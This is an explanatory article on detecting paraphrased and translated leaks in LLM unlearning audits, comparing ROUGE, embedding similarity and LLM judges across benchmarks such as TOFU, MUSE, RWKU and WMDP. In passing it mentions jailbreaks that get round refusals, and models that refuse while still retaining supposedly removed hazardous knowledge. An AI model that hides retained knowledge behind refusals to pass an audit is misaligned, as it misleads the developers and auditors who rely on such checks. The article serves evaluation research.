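# Detecting paraphrased and translated reproduction in audits of machine unlearning

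## What an unlearning audit measures and where wording enters

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen material. For a large language model, that material might be a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book, or technical knowledge that the developer thinks is too hazardous to share. The obvious method is to train a new model from scratch without the material, but for a large model this costs far too much to repeat with every request. Developers instead give the existing model a short round of extra training to remove the material, hoping the result will be close to a retrained model. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls retraining from scratch exact unlearning and the shorter method approximate unlearning.

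Approximate unlearning does not guarantee that the target material has been removed from a model, so an unlearning audit checks whether it has. The auditor typically asks the model about that material and measures how closely the replies match the original wording. A model can therefore restate a fact in different words or another language and score as though it had forgotten it.

### What the model should lose and what it should keep

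The forget set contains the texts or facts that the model should lose, and the retain set contains those it should keep. A careful audit also compares the model with a retain-only model, which is trained without the forget set. This comparison model shows what a model that never learned the material would output.

An auditor needs that comparison because a model that knows nothing about the removed text can still score above zero. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 invented authors, so that no existing model could know anything about them. Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, scored 0.36 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answers before training on these authors and 0.98 after. It presumably scored as high as 0.36 because the correct answers repeat much of the questions' wording. A retain-only model may well score higher than that, because it has learned the style of the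 answers from the other authors. Unlearning can also go too far. Lee and colleagues point out that if a model does abnormally badly on a text, an outsider can infer that the text was once in the training data.

The retain-only model takes little compute to train when the test data describes invented authors. Researchers add information about these authors to an existing model in a brief extra round of training (fine-tuning), so they can repeat that round without the forget set. Nobody can retrain a commercial model on trillions of words for an audit, and Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors usually have no access to the training data. The auditor of a real system therefore has to estimate what a model that never saw the forget set would have produced.

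### Removing knowledge and training a model to refuse

A model can refuse to answer a question and still have the knowledge needed to answer it. Developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, but users routinely get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for unlearning on the grounds that a jailbroken model cannot provide knowledge it does not have. They also concede that a supposedly unlearned model might keep the knowledge and merely refuse to provide it.

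In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about a chosen famous person. Its score on direct questions about such people fell from 76.4 to 13.4 out of 100, but its score on filling in a missing word or phrase in sentences about the same people fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. An auditor who asked only direct questions would have judged the unlearning successful, although the model had kept most of the knowledge and learned to refuse one kind of request for it.

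Researchers have not agreed on how a model should respond after unlearning. Qiu and colleagues find three standards in use: the model should avoid producing the content, say outright that it doesn't know, or answer as a retrained model would. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve unlearning methods into three families, one of which trains the model to refuse explicitly. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that treats unlearning as learning to refuse, and evaluates the result on the same benchmarks as other methods. Its refusing model scored 13.1 on direct questions about famous people and 33.2 on questions designed to coax the answer out. A refusal reproduces none of the removed material in any wording or language, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone.

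### Four benchmarks and how they score an answer

Most published results rest on a handful of public test sets. TOFU has 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of its 200 invented authors. A model first learns all of them and must then lose 2, 10 or 20 authors. Maini and colleagues score the result in three ways. They look up the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer, meaning the correct answer or original passage with which an auditor compares the output. They compare the model's own reply with the reference answer by ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest run of words, in order but not necessarily adjacent, that two texts share. And they compute a Truth Ratio:

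Truth Ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) ÷ (probability of a paraphrase of the right answer)

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. For one author the paraphrase reads "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a wrong answer has "Romance" in the last place. A low ratio means that the model still leans towards the truth. The researchers then test statistically whether the ratios over the whole forget set look like those of the retain-only model. This is the one score in TOFU that allows for rewording, but it covers a single paraphrase written in advance, and it never looks at what the model writes when left to answer for itself.

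MUSE uses BBC news articles collected after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. For the verbatim score, Lee and colleagues give the model the opening of a passage and compare its continuation with the true one. For the knowledge score, they ask questions that GPT-4 wrote from the text. Both scores are computed with ROUGE, so the knowledge score also measures shared words. For example, one reference answer is "The SNP's new treasurer", and a model that replied "He now looks after the party's finances" would reveal the fact but score close to zero. MUSE also has a privacy score, which measures whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was in the training data.

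RWKU targets 200 famous people and supplies only their names, with no forget or retain texts. Jin and colleagues wrote 13,131 probes for the knowledge to be lost: 3,268 sentences with blanks, 2,879 direct questions, and 6,984 adversarial questions of nine types. Some adversarial questions ask the model to play an expert, some replace key terms with synonyms, and some are written in French, German or Spanish. All the probes are again scored with ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the reply.

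WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while the survey by Qiu and colleagues lists 3,668. The questions deliberately cover knowledge related to the most dangerous material rather than that material itself. To score a model, the auditor takes the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability and counts how often it is correct. Random guessing gives 25 percent. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also treats lower accuracy on WMDP as stronger unlearning.

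The model writes no sentences in this procedure, so rewording cannot cause the scorer to miss an answer. For the same reason, WMDP doesn't test whether the model can give hazardous knowledge in free text, which is how a user would actually receive it. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they infer this from multiple-choice answers and did only a small test in free text. They ran an automated jailbreak against the unlearned model with one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, and got gibberish. Fan and colleagues tested more broadly, with open questions that the model had to answer in its own words, and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked. A good WMDP score shows that the model has stopped picking the right letter, but the model may still be able to explain the material.

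### From question to verdict

All these audits have the same four steps. The auditor asks the model a question, the model answers, a detector compares the answer with the reference answer, and a rule combines many such comparisons into a verdict on the model. A detector here is any procedure that decides whether an output reproduces the removed material. It may be a word count, another neural network or a human reader.

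A harmless example will serve throughout. Suppose a model should forget when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. The auditor asks how long after launch it happened, and the reference answer is "The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch". Consider three possible replies:

| | Reply | Does it leak the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Breakup came one minute and thirteen seconds into the flight | Yes, in other words |
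| Answer B | The shuttle broke apart 37 seconds after launch | No, the time is wrong |
| Answer C | Die Raumfähre zerbrach 73 Sekunden nach dem Start | Yes, in German |

A good detector flags A and C and passes B. The question already states that the shuttle broke apart, so only the time can leak. But B repeats seven of the reference answer's eight words, while A and C share almost none of them.

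Wording enters an unlearning audit in two places. The auditor may ask the question in other words (query paraphrase), and the model may reproduce the removed content in other words (answer paraphrase). Maini and colleagues raised both worries in 2024, noting that an unlearning method might change the model's behaviour only around the questions used in training, and that a correct answer can be phrased in many ways.

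The two problems are easy to confuse because both lead to the same mistaken verdict. Suppose the model has learned to fail on "How long after launch did the shuttle break apart?" but would still respond correctly to "At what point in the flight was the shuttle lost?" An auditor who asks only the first question misses the leak, and no detector can flag a sentence the model did not produce. Suppose instead that the model replies to the first question with Answer A. That reply leaks the information, but an auditor who counts shared words overlooks it, and asking more questions won't help if the detector misses the leak in every reply.

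Each problem needs its own fix, and an audit can easily fix one and leave the other. RWKU varies its questions widely, even across languages, but still scores replies by the words they share with the reference answer. A German question can therefore draw a German reply that reveals the fact but scores low against an English reference answer. TOFU's Truth Ratio has the opposite gap because it rewords the answer but keeps the original question. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems, each with its own change. It replaces ROUGE with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an output conveys the reference answer, and it words each question in many different ways.

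Unlearned models do paraphrase answers in practice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied a widely used unlearning method to a small Llama model that had learned the TOFU authors. Asked which language one of them writes in, the original model had replied that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning, it replied "She mainly writes in English". ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20, which looks like forgetting, but the reply still gave the correct language. The researchers suggest that this happens because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, so when training makes the exact sentence less likely, much of its probability moves to sentences that mean nearly the same. If that is right, unlearning against fixed wording tends to produce the kind of leak that a word-overlap audit misses. A cruder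 method left the model repeating the word "always", and that reply scored zero, better than any sensible reply could, although a retain-only model would not produce it either.

### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

A miss, or false negative, is a leak that the detector does not flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a flagged output that contains no removed material. In the shuttle example, a detector that relies on shared wording would probably miss the leaks in replies A and C and raise a false alarm on B.

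Two rates summarise such errors over many outputs. Sensitivity is the share of real leaks that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it does not flag. For example, if 100 of 1,000 outputs leak, a detector that flags 60 of the leaks and 45 of the 900 harmless outputs has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a detector can achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging every output or perfect specificity by flagging none.

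Misses are the more obvious danger in an audit, since they let a developer certify a model that still has the knowledge. False alarms also do harm because they lead the developer to unlearn more aggressively, and Jin and colleagues found that unlearning one person tends to damage the model's knowledge of related people and topics.

Measuring either rate requires knowing the truth independently of the detector. One way is to train models with and without the facts in question. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on a set of TOFU facts, presented in varied formats and wordings, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. They then measured how well each score separated the two groups. The result for ROUGE was 0.79, which means that if one model is drawn at random from each group, the one trained on the facts gets the higher score about 79 percent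 of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This tests verdicts on whole models, each averaged over hundreds of questions, so errors on one answer can cancel errors on another. Singh and colleagues instead compared detectors with human judgments of the answers to 360 questions, which lets misses and false alarms be counted answer by answer.

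## Exact matching and word-overlap scores

The simplest detector is exact match, which flags an output only if it is identical to the reference answer. Auditors usually ignore capitalization and punctuation, and for long passages they look for any long stretch of shared text. Exact match rarely raises a false alarm, because a model is unlikely to produce a long passage word for word by chance. But it misses leaks that are worded differently. None of the three shuttle replies is identical to "The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch", so exact match passes all three, including the two leaks.

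An auditor can also search for the key item alone. Searching the replies for "73" correctly flags Answer C and passes Answer B, but it still misses "one minute and thirteen seconds" in Answer A. This method works only for facts that can be reduced to a single name or number.

Researchers studying memorisation found this weakness before most unlearning benchmarks existed. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that makes the model choose a different token (a word or piece of a word) whenever its choice would complete a ten-token sequence on a stored list from the training data. The filter stopped verbatim copying, but the models still produced near-copies with changed spelling, different spacing or a synonym. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an option to block suggestions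 that match public code, but it also let memorised code through after slight changes of style.

Ippolito and colleagues then counted near-copies using BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many of an output's short word sequences also occur in the reference. They treated anything above 0.75 as memorised, which in the worst case doubled the amount of memorised text they found. They chose this threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it may count too much or too little. A developer could add a filter against exact copies to a model that had forgotten nothing, and the model would pass an unlearning audit based on exact match.

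### Counting shared words and phrases

Overlap scores give partial credit, so a copy with one changed word still scores high. Most of them count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The auditor lists the n-grams in the reference answer, counts how many also occur in the output, and divides:

n-gram recall = (reference n-grams that also occur in the output) ÷ (all n-grams in the reference)

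Dividing by the number of n-grams in the output instead gives precision, the share of the output that comes from the reference.

The shuttle reference has eight words and seven word pairs. Answer B, which gives the wrong time, shares seven of the words and five of the pairs. Answer A shares two words, "the" and "seconds", and no pairs. Answer C shares only "73".

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) turned this kind of counting into a standard software package. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and the package was built to grade automatic summaries against summaries written by people. Lin puts the work of human grading for one large evaluation at more than 3,000 hours.

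### ROUGE-L step by step

ROUGE-L drops the fixed length n and uses the longest run of shared words in order, gaps allowed, which is called the longest common subsequence, or LCS. If the reference has m words and the output has n words, then

Recall R = LCS ÷ m

Precision P = LCS ÷ n

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R) = 2 × LCS ÷ (m + n)

F1 is high only when recall and precision are both high. Some evaluations report recall alone, as RWKU does.

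Answer A has ten words. It shares "the" and "seconds" with the reference, but "the" comes first in the reference and second in the reply, so only one of them can count. The score is 2 × 1 ÷ (8 + 10), or about 0.11. The other two replies have eight words each:

| | Leaks the fact? | LCS | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (reworded) | Yes | 1 | 0.11 |
| Answer B (wrong time) | No | 7 | 0.875 |
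| Answer C (German) | Yes | 1 | 0.125 |

The false answer scores highest by a wide margin. An auditor who flags everything above 0.3 would get all three replies wrong, and any cut-off low enough to catch A and C would also flag B.

This happens because ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight, including the seven that carry no part of the fact. Lin's own example has the same problem. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" still scores 0.5 despite having the opposite meaning. Lin uses the example to show an advantage of ROUGE-L over counting word pairs, which gives both sentences the same score.

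That matters less for Lin's purpose. Lin tested ROUGE by comparing each summarising system's average score with its average mark from human graders, over at least 29 summaries per system and often well over a hundred. A good correlation between these averages is weak evidence that ROUGE can be used to judge whether a single reply revealed a particular fact.

Lin also allowed several reference texts, because there can be more than one good summary, and took the best match among them. This helps with some rewordings. If the auditor adds a second reference, "The shuttle was lost one minute and thirteen seconds into its flight", answer A scores 0.64. Answer B still scores 0.875, because adding references can never lower a score. Extra references therefore reduce misses but not false alarms, and they help only with rewordings the auditor thought of in advance.

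### Measuring knowledge with the same formula

The verbatim and knowledge scores that Lee and colleagues use in MUSE both average ROUGE over many texts, and differ only in which texts they average over. The knowledge score is still useful because a method can do almost perfectly on the verbatim score and much worse on the knowledge score. Who's Harry Potter, one of the methods they tested, cut the verbatim score on the Harry Potter books from 99.8 to 18.0 out of 100, close to the 14.3 of a model trained without the books. But it lowered the knowledge score only from 59.4 to 55.7, while the model trained without the books scored 28.9.

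Short reference answers probably explain why word counting can detect this. Pang and colleagues list some of their questions for the same books, and two have one-word reference answers, "Norbert" (the name of Hagrid's dragon) and "Fourteen" (the number of years Snape has taught at Hogwarts). With a one-word reference, a wrong answer such as "Thirteen" scores zero, so the false alarm in the shuttle example cannot happen. Correct answers can still score low, however. "14 years" scores zero, and "The dragon was called Norbert" has perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.33, because four of its five words are not in the reference.

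Low scores can also be misleading. The models that Lee and colleagues trained without the forget set scored 33.1 for knowledge on the news articles and 28.9 on the books, so successful unlearning should give a score near 30. On the news articles, two methods scored zero for both verbatim text and knowledge, but the resulting models had stopped working, since they also scored zero on questions about the material they were supposed to keep. Refusals also push the score below the target. On TOFU, Pang and colleagues report ROUGE-L of 0.408 for the retain-only model and 0.132 for a model they trained to refuse.

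### Errors in both directions

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) show both kinds of error on TOFU in *Revisiting the Past*, which introduces an unlearning method that uses earlier saved copies of a model. When the unlearned model gave a wrong fact in the usual sentence pattern, ROUGE-L was high, as though the model had remembered. On questions about authors it was supposed to remember, the model sometimes gave the right fact in new words, and ROUGE-L was low, as though it had forgotten. An auditor could therefore underrate the same model on both forgetting and retention.

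To get around this, Rezaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each reply with a set of candidate answers: the true one, the retain-only model's answer and several wrong ones. They asked it to pick the candidate whose facts were closest to the reply. The table compares this method with ROUGE-L for a 7-billion-parameter model that had to forget 20 authors.

| Model | ROUGE-L on forgotten authors | True answer judged closest |
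|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.71 | 81% |
| Retain-only | 0.37 | 1% |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 52% |
| NPO | 0.33 | 29% |
| Rezaei and colleagues' method | 0.33 | 16% |
| RMU | 0.14 | 8% |

UNDIAL, NPO and RMU are unlearning methods from other groups. UNDIAL has almost the same ROUGE-L score as the retain-only model, which never saw the authors. Yet for about half the questions, UNDIAL's replies were closer in factual content to the true answer than to any alternative. Extraction strength, a stricter measure based on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest exactly, did not detect this either. It was 0.99 before unlearning, 0.07 for the retain-only model and 0.06 for UNDIAL. NPO and Rezaei and colleagues' method have the same ROUGE-L score, but the true answer was closest almost twice as often for NPO.

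These percentages are not leak rates, because the closest of several candidates may still not match closely. The retain-only model's 1 percent is also low by construction, since its own answer was among the candidates. But the differences between methods are large, and ROUGE-L mostly fails to show them.

### When word overlap works

The best evidence for word overlap comes from Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned the TOFU authors and applied four unlearning methods, each meant to remove two of these authors. They then tested the four resulting models in English with 40 questions about the two authors, each asked in eight adversarial styles, which gave 1,280 replies. An LLM judge that they had trained on TOFU rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed.

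The judge's ratings and ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.924. Gupta and colleagues found only 27 replies, about 2 percent, where the judge's rating was above 0.6 but ROUGE-L was below 0.4.

A likely reason is that these models leaked facts in the same words they had learned them in. When asked where one author was born, a model repeated the reference sentence exactly, and both scores were 1.0. TOFU answers are mostly one sentence long, and the original model had learned those sentences. Where a model tends to repeat learned sentences, word overlap is a reasonable first check that takes little compute. The result also gives less reason to worry that unlearning pushes models into paraphrase, as in the reply "She mainly writes in English". That clearly happens, but it was not the main way these models leaked facts.

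One reason not to rely too heavily on the correlation is that the 27 cases include only replies the judge rated highly. Gupta and colleagues had ten replies checked by hand, and the judge gave the one partly correct answer in new words a score of 0.214, far too low to count among the 27. The number of reworded leaks could therefore be well above 27.

Two scores can also agree because they make the same mistake. In one example from the manual check, the reference answer gives an author's father as a florist and his mother as a game developer, while the model's reply gives an architect and a journalist. Both facts are wrong, but the sentence has the same pattern, and the reply scored 0.739 from the judge and nearly 0.8 on ROUGE-L. Such replies raise the correlation between the two scores even though both are wrong.

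For that check, one of the researchers read the ten replies without seeing the scores and decided whether each gave away the fact. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The judge's verdicts matched the researcher's in seven cases, with two false alarms and one missed leak among the rest. In the missed reply, the model gave the correct fact in its first sentence, then added more than a hundred words of disclaimers. The F1 form of ROUGE-L has the same weakness, because every extra word lowers precision.

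Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that ten hand-picked replies and one reader cannot establish how accurate the judge is. The ratings still cast doubt on the cut-off. Four of the ten fell between 0.189 and 0.214, and no cut-off would correctly separate the two of those replies that leaked from the two that did not.

This affects the stress test's main result, in which the judge flagged between 72.8 and 84.3 percent of replies as leaks, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5 percent for the model without unlearning. The exact replies show that a good deal of knowledge survived, but it is harder to say how much, because Gupta and colleagues give no figure for a retain-only model, which would show how often the judge flags a plausible guess.

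### Reading a score of zero in another script

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages, without adversarial framing, and put them to the same four unlearned models. This time they used ROUGE-L and counted a score above 0.3 as a leak. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95 percent) leaked by this measure. Of these, 16 were replies to German questions, 8 to Spanish, 5 to French, 4 to Chinese, and none to Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

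Gupta and colleagues warn against comparing 2.95 percent directly with the English results, and note that they never checked the 0.3 cut-off against human judgment. A more basic problem is that the zeros in those three languages may come from the scoring alone, in which case they would not show that the facts had become unreachable. Whether they do depends on the language of the reference answers and on the ROUGE software, and Gupta and colleagues specify neither. They report that 279 of 280 translated questions passed a check, but that check did not cover how the replies were scored.

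If the reference answers are left in English, a reply in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese has almost no words in common with them, whatever its content. The problem is more severe than it was for Answer C, because German shares an alphabet with English and keeps most names as they are.

If Gupta and colleagues also translated the reference answers, the result would depend on how the software splits text into words. *CrisiLangs* (2026), a study of crisis warnings in five languages, reports that the widely used package rouge_score keeps only Latin letters and digits by default. Only about 2 percent of the words in the Bulgarian reference texts and 5 percent in the Greek ones were left, all of them numbers or names in Latin script. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) likewise warns of zero or near-zero scores for non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies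 a suitable word splitter. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025), which tried ROUGE on Bengali stories, calls this the "Zero-ROUGE phenomenon". With the default setting, a model could repeat an Arabic reference answer word for word and still score zero.

In the shuttle example, a correct Arabic reply could write the number as "73". The default setting deletes everything except that number, which leaves a one-word reply. Its score against the English reference is 2 × 1 ÷ (8 + 1), or 0.22, which is below the cut-off, so the leak goes unflagged.

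One better package, *multilingual rouge*, removes only punctuation and can split words by the rules of particular languages. If Gupta and colleagues used translated references and software of this kind, their zero scores mean that no reply came close to the expected wording. ROUGE-L would still miss paraphrases, and it may be a poor guide in some of these languages. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with human ratings of summaries in languages with complex word forms, such as Arabic and Hebrew. The correlation was -0.23 with ordinary word splitting and only 0.08 with a better method.

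The positive results are doubtful as well. On TOFU, retain-only models average about 0.37 to 0.41 in English, so a cut-off of 0.3 would flag many answers from a model that never learned the facts. In German, a long name can be enough to lift a wrong answer above the cut-off. If the reference answer is "Author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male", a German reply that gave the full name but called the author a woman would score above 0.5. The German rate was also exactly 10 percent for all four unlearning methods, which suggests that it depends more on the questions or the scoring than on what each method removed.

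Asking the model the same translated questions before unlearning, and scoring the replies in the same way, would be a simple control that settles much of this. If the model already scored zero in Arabic at that point, the zeros would reflect the scoring or the model's weak Arabic, and would not be evidence of unlearning. Gupta and colleagues do not report this control.

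## Embedding similarity and the search for rephrased copies

Word-overlap scores miss rewordings because they compare only words. Other detectors turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare these lists, so two texts can match without sharing a word.

### How a text becomes a list of numbers

A neural network produces the embedding. It splits the text into tokens, gives each token a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and combines these lists into one, often by averaging them. The combined list usually has a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, however long the text is. Developers train the network on pairs of related texts, such as a sentence and its paraphrase, until related texts get similar lists and unrelated texts get different ones.

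The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (-4, 3) give 0. The score runs from -1 to 1.

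A single embedding, like the F1 form of ROUGE-L, can miss a leak in a long reply because it mostly represents the rest of the text. One remedy is to cut both texts into short overlapping pieces, compare each piece of one with each piece of the other, and keep the highest score. NVIDIA does this with 512-byte pieces, roughly 85 English words each, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of its language models.

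BERTScore, a widely used score built on Google's BERT language model, compares individual tokens. For each token in the reference answer, it finds the most similar token in the output by cosine similarity, then averages these similarities to get the recall. Doing the same for each token in the output gives the precision, and the two combine into an F1 as in ROUGE-L. In the shuttle example, "flight" in Answer A would get partial credit for resembling "launch", where ROUGE-L gives none. But Answer B, with the wrong time, would still score close to 1, because seven of its eight words match exactly and "37" is a close match for "73". BERTScore can give rare words more weight, but this helps only if the network represents the two numbers differently.

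### Why one cut-off does not fit all subjects

The auditor still has to decide how high a score counts as a leak. A cut-off that is too high misses rewordings, and one that is too low flags harmless texts on the same subject. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how similar exam questions within a subject are to one another and found large differences between subjects. A cut-off of 0.8 would suit abstract algebra but miss rewordings in sociology, while a cut-off of 0.4 would raise many false alarms in algebra.

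Scores also depend on the embedding model. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared several models on pairs of sentences that people had rated as very different in meaning. Most models gave these pairs scores between 0.2 and 0.8, but models in the popular E5 family gave them scores between 0.6 and 1. A cut-off of 0.6 would therefore flag essentially all of these pairs with an E5 model. E5 can still be useful because its scores rise with human ratings of similarity, but an auditor cannot carry a cut-off over from one model to another.

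Specialised subjects make the problem worse. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) notes that cybersecurity texts tend to resemble one another because they share so much terminology, and it raises the similarity cut-off to 0.8 to avoid counting general security discussions as copies. An unlearning audit has the same difficulty, because any sensible reply to a question about the shuttle will discuss the shuttle, whether or not it gives the right time.

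One solution is to score a retain-only model's replies on each subject and set that subject's cut-off above nearly all of the scores. Without a retain-only model, the auditor would need people to label a sample of replies for each subject.

### Changed numbers, negations and names

In the shuttle replies, the false Answer B scored higher on ROUGE-L than the correct Answer A, so no cut-off could accept A and reject B. Measurements on similar sentences suggest that embeddings could well have the same problem.

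*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 invented finance questions, each paired with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, the answers to "Who owns over 15% of the company?" were that an investor owns 20 percent and that she owns 5 percent. On average, the models gave the correct answer the higher cosine similarity only 54 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. The average was 52.5 percent for two-digit whole numbers, such as 73 and 37. The best result for any model and number format was 74.2 percent, for numbers such as 0.8.

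This test is harder than an audit in one respect, because the model has to represent that 20 is more than 15, while an auditor only needs to know whether two numbers are the same. A smaller experiment by Deng and colleagues is closer to the auditor's problem. They wrote 1,000 copies of a sentence about a shareholding, changing only the size of the holding from 1 to 1,000, and compared each copy with the next. The similarities were all close to 1. When they embedded the numbers without the sentence, the scores were lower and more spread out, so the shared wording seems to make different numbers harder to tell apart. Most reference answers in an audit are full sentences, so they are likely to have the same problem.

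Negation causes similar trouble. One of Cao's examples is the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". The model gte-base gave a true paraphrase of it a similarity of 0.82 and a negated copy 0.94. Eight of the nine models in this example scored the negated copy higher, and the other gave a tie. The models did better on a larger set of sentences. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored higher than the negated copy in 77 percent of cases.

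The effect of negation on similarity scores varies by embedding model. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of medical reports, three embedding models gave "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" similarities of 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. In long sentences, negation can fail to lower the similarity at all. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a 40-word sentence about research grants, which had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

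There is less evidence about names. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports that, with the dot product alone, scores for similar names, such as John Adams and John Hamm, overlapped heavily with scores for identical ones. Cosine similarity on short phrases separated them better. In benchmarks such as TOFU and RWKU, the removed fact is often a person, a place or a book title, so how well these measures distinguish names deserves a proper test.

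Deng and colleagues suggest that the cause is how developers train these models, which emphasizes the overall meaning of a sentence or paragraph. Cao shows that giving more weight to the parts of an embedding that respond to negation helps considerably, without retraining the model. But this correction handles only negation, so an auditor would need another method for numbers and names. On its own, a high cosine similarity is good evidence that a reply is about the same thing as the reference answer, but much weaker evidence that it gives the same fact.

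### The 2023 test on rephrased questions

The best-known test of embeddings as copy detectors comes from research on benchmark contamination. If a model's training data contains the questions from a public test, its score on that test will be too high. Developers therefore search the training data for copies and remove them, which is called decontamination. An unlearning auditor does a similar search, but for copies of a reference answer instead of a test question.

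Yang and colleagues suspected that detectors were missing reworded copies. They took questions from three subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and had a language model reword them in English or translate them into Chinese. For each subject, they used 100 pairs that matched an original question with its reworded version and 100 random pairs. They scored each detector by F1, which here combines the share of reworded pairs it flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Random guessing gives an F1 of 0.5.

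| Detector | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reworded in English** | | | |
| Shared run of ten words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embedding model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Multilingual embedding model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |
| **Translated into Chinese** | | | |
| Shared run of ten words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embedding model | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
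| Multilingual embedding model | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 |

The zeros for word matching are partly a result of how the rewordings were made. The procedure tried again whenever a detector such as word matching still caught the new version, so it favoured rewordings that this kind of detector cannot catch. The zeros do still show that such rewordings are easy to produce.

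The English embedding model did well on English rewordings and almost completely failed on translations. The multilingual model handled translations, but its F1 of 0.111 on reworded US history questions means it found only about 6 of the 100. Yang and colleagues do not explain this result. The same model scored 0.985 on Chinese translations in that subject, so US history was not the obstacle. Both embedding models used a cut-off of 0.5 throughout. An auditor who tested the multilingual model only on sociology would have thought it nearly perfect.

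The most reliable method worked in two stages. An embedding search picked out the training texts most similar to each test question, and GPT-4 then decided whether each text was a rephrasing of that question. The search stage is needed because having a large language model compare every test question with millions of training texts would be too expensive.

The researchers ran the same kind of test on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems from OpenAI. They rewrote the solutions in Python and translated them into other programming languages.

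| Detector | Rewritten in Python | Translated into C | Translated into JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from a code model | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| English embedding model | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

Surprisingly, an embedding model for ordinary text did better than embeddings from CodeLlama, a language model specialised in code. On translations into C, CodeLlama's embeddings did worse than guessing. Some of the gap may come from the cut-offs, which were 0.9 for CodeLlama and 0.6 for the text model.

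Yang and colleagues also found reworded HumanEval problems in real training data. A sample of The Stack, a large public collection of code, contained reworded versions of 31 of the 164 problems. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 21. Reworded copies can evidently get into training data unintentionally.

The main weakness of these tests is that random pairs are easy to reject. Two random questions about US history seldom concern the same event, and none of the pairs was built to resemble the shuttle reference and Answer B. High F1 scores are therefore weak evidence about false alarms on pairs that are similar but not copies. In a set of school maths problems, the researchers did find two questions with the same structure but different names and numbers. They left open whether that should count as a copy.

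### Harder tests since 2023

Companies have since adopted the two-stage design. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small language models, sends every match scoring above 0.8 to an LLM judge and then to a human reader. NVIDIA's version, which has the most informative published test, shortlists candidates by both shared word runs and embeddings, then uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the shortlist.

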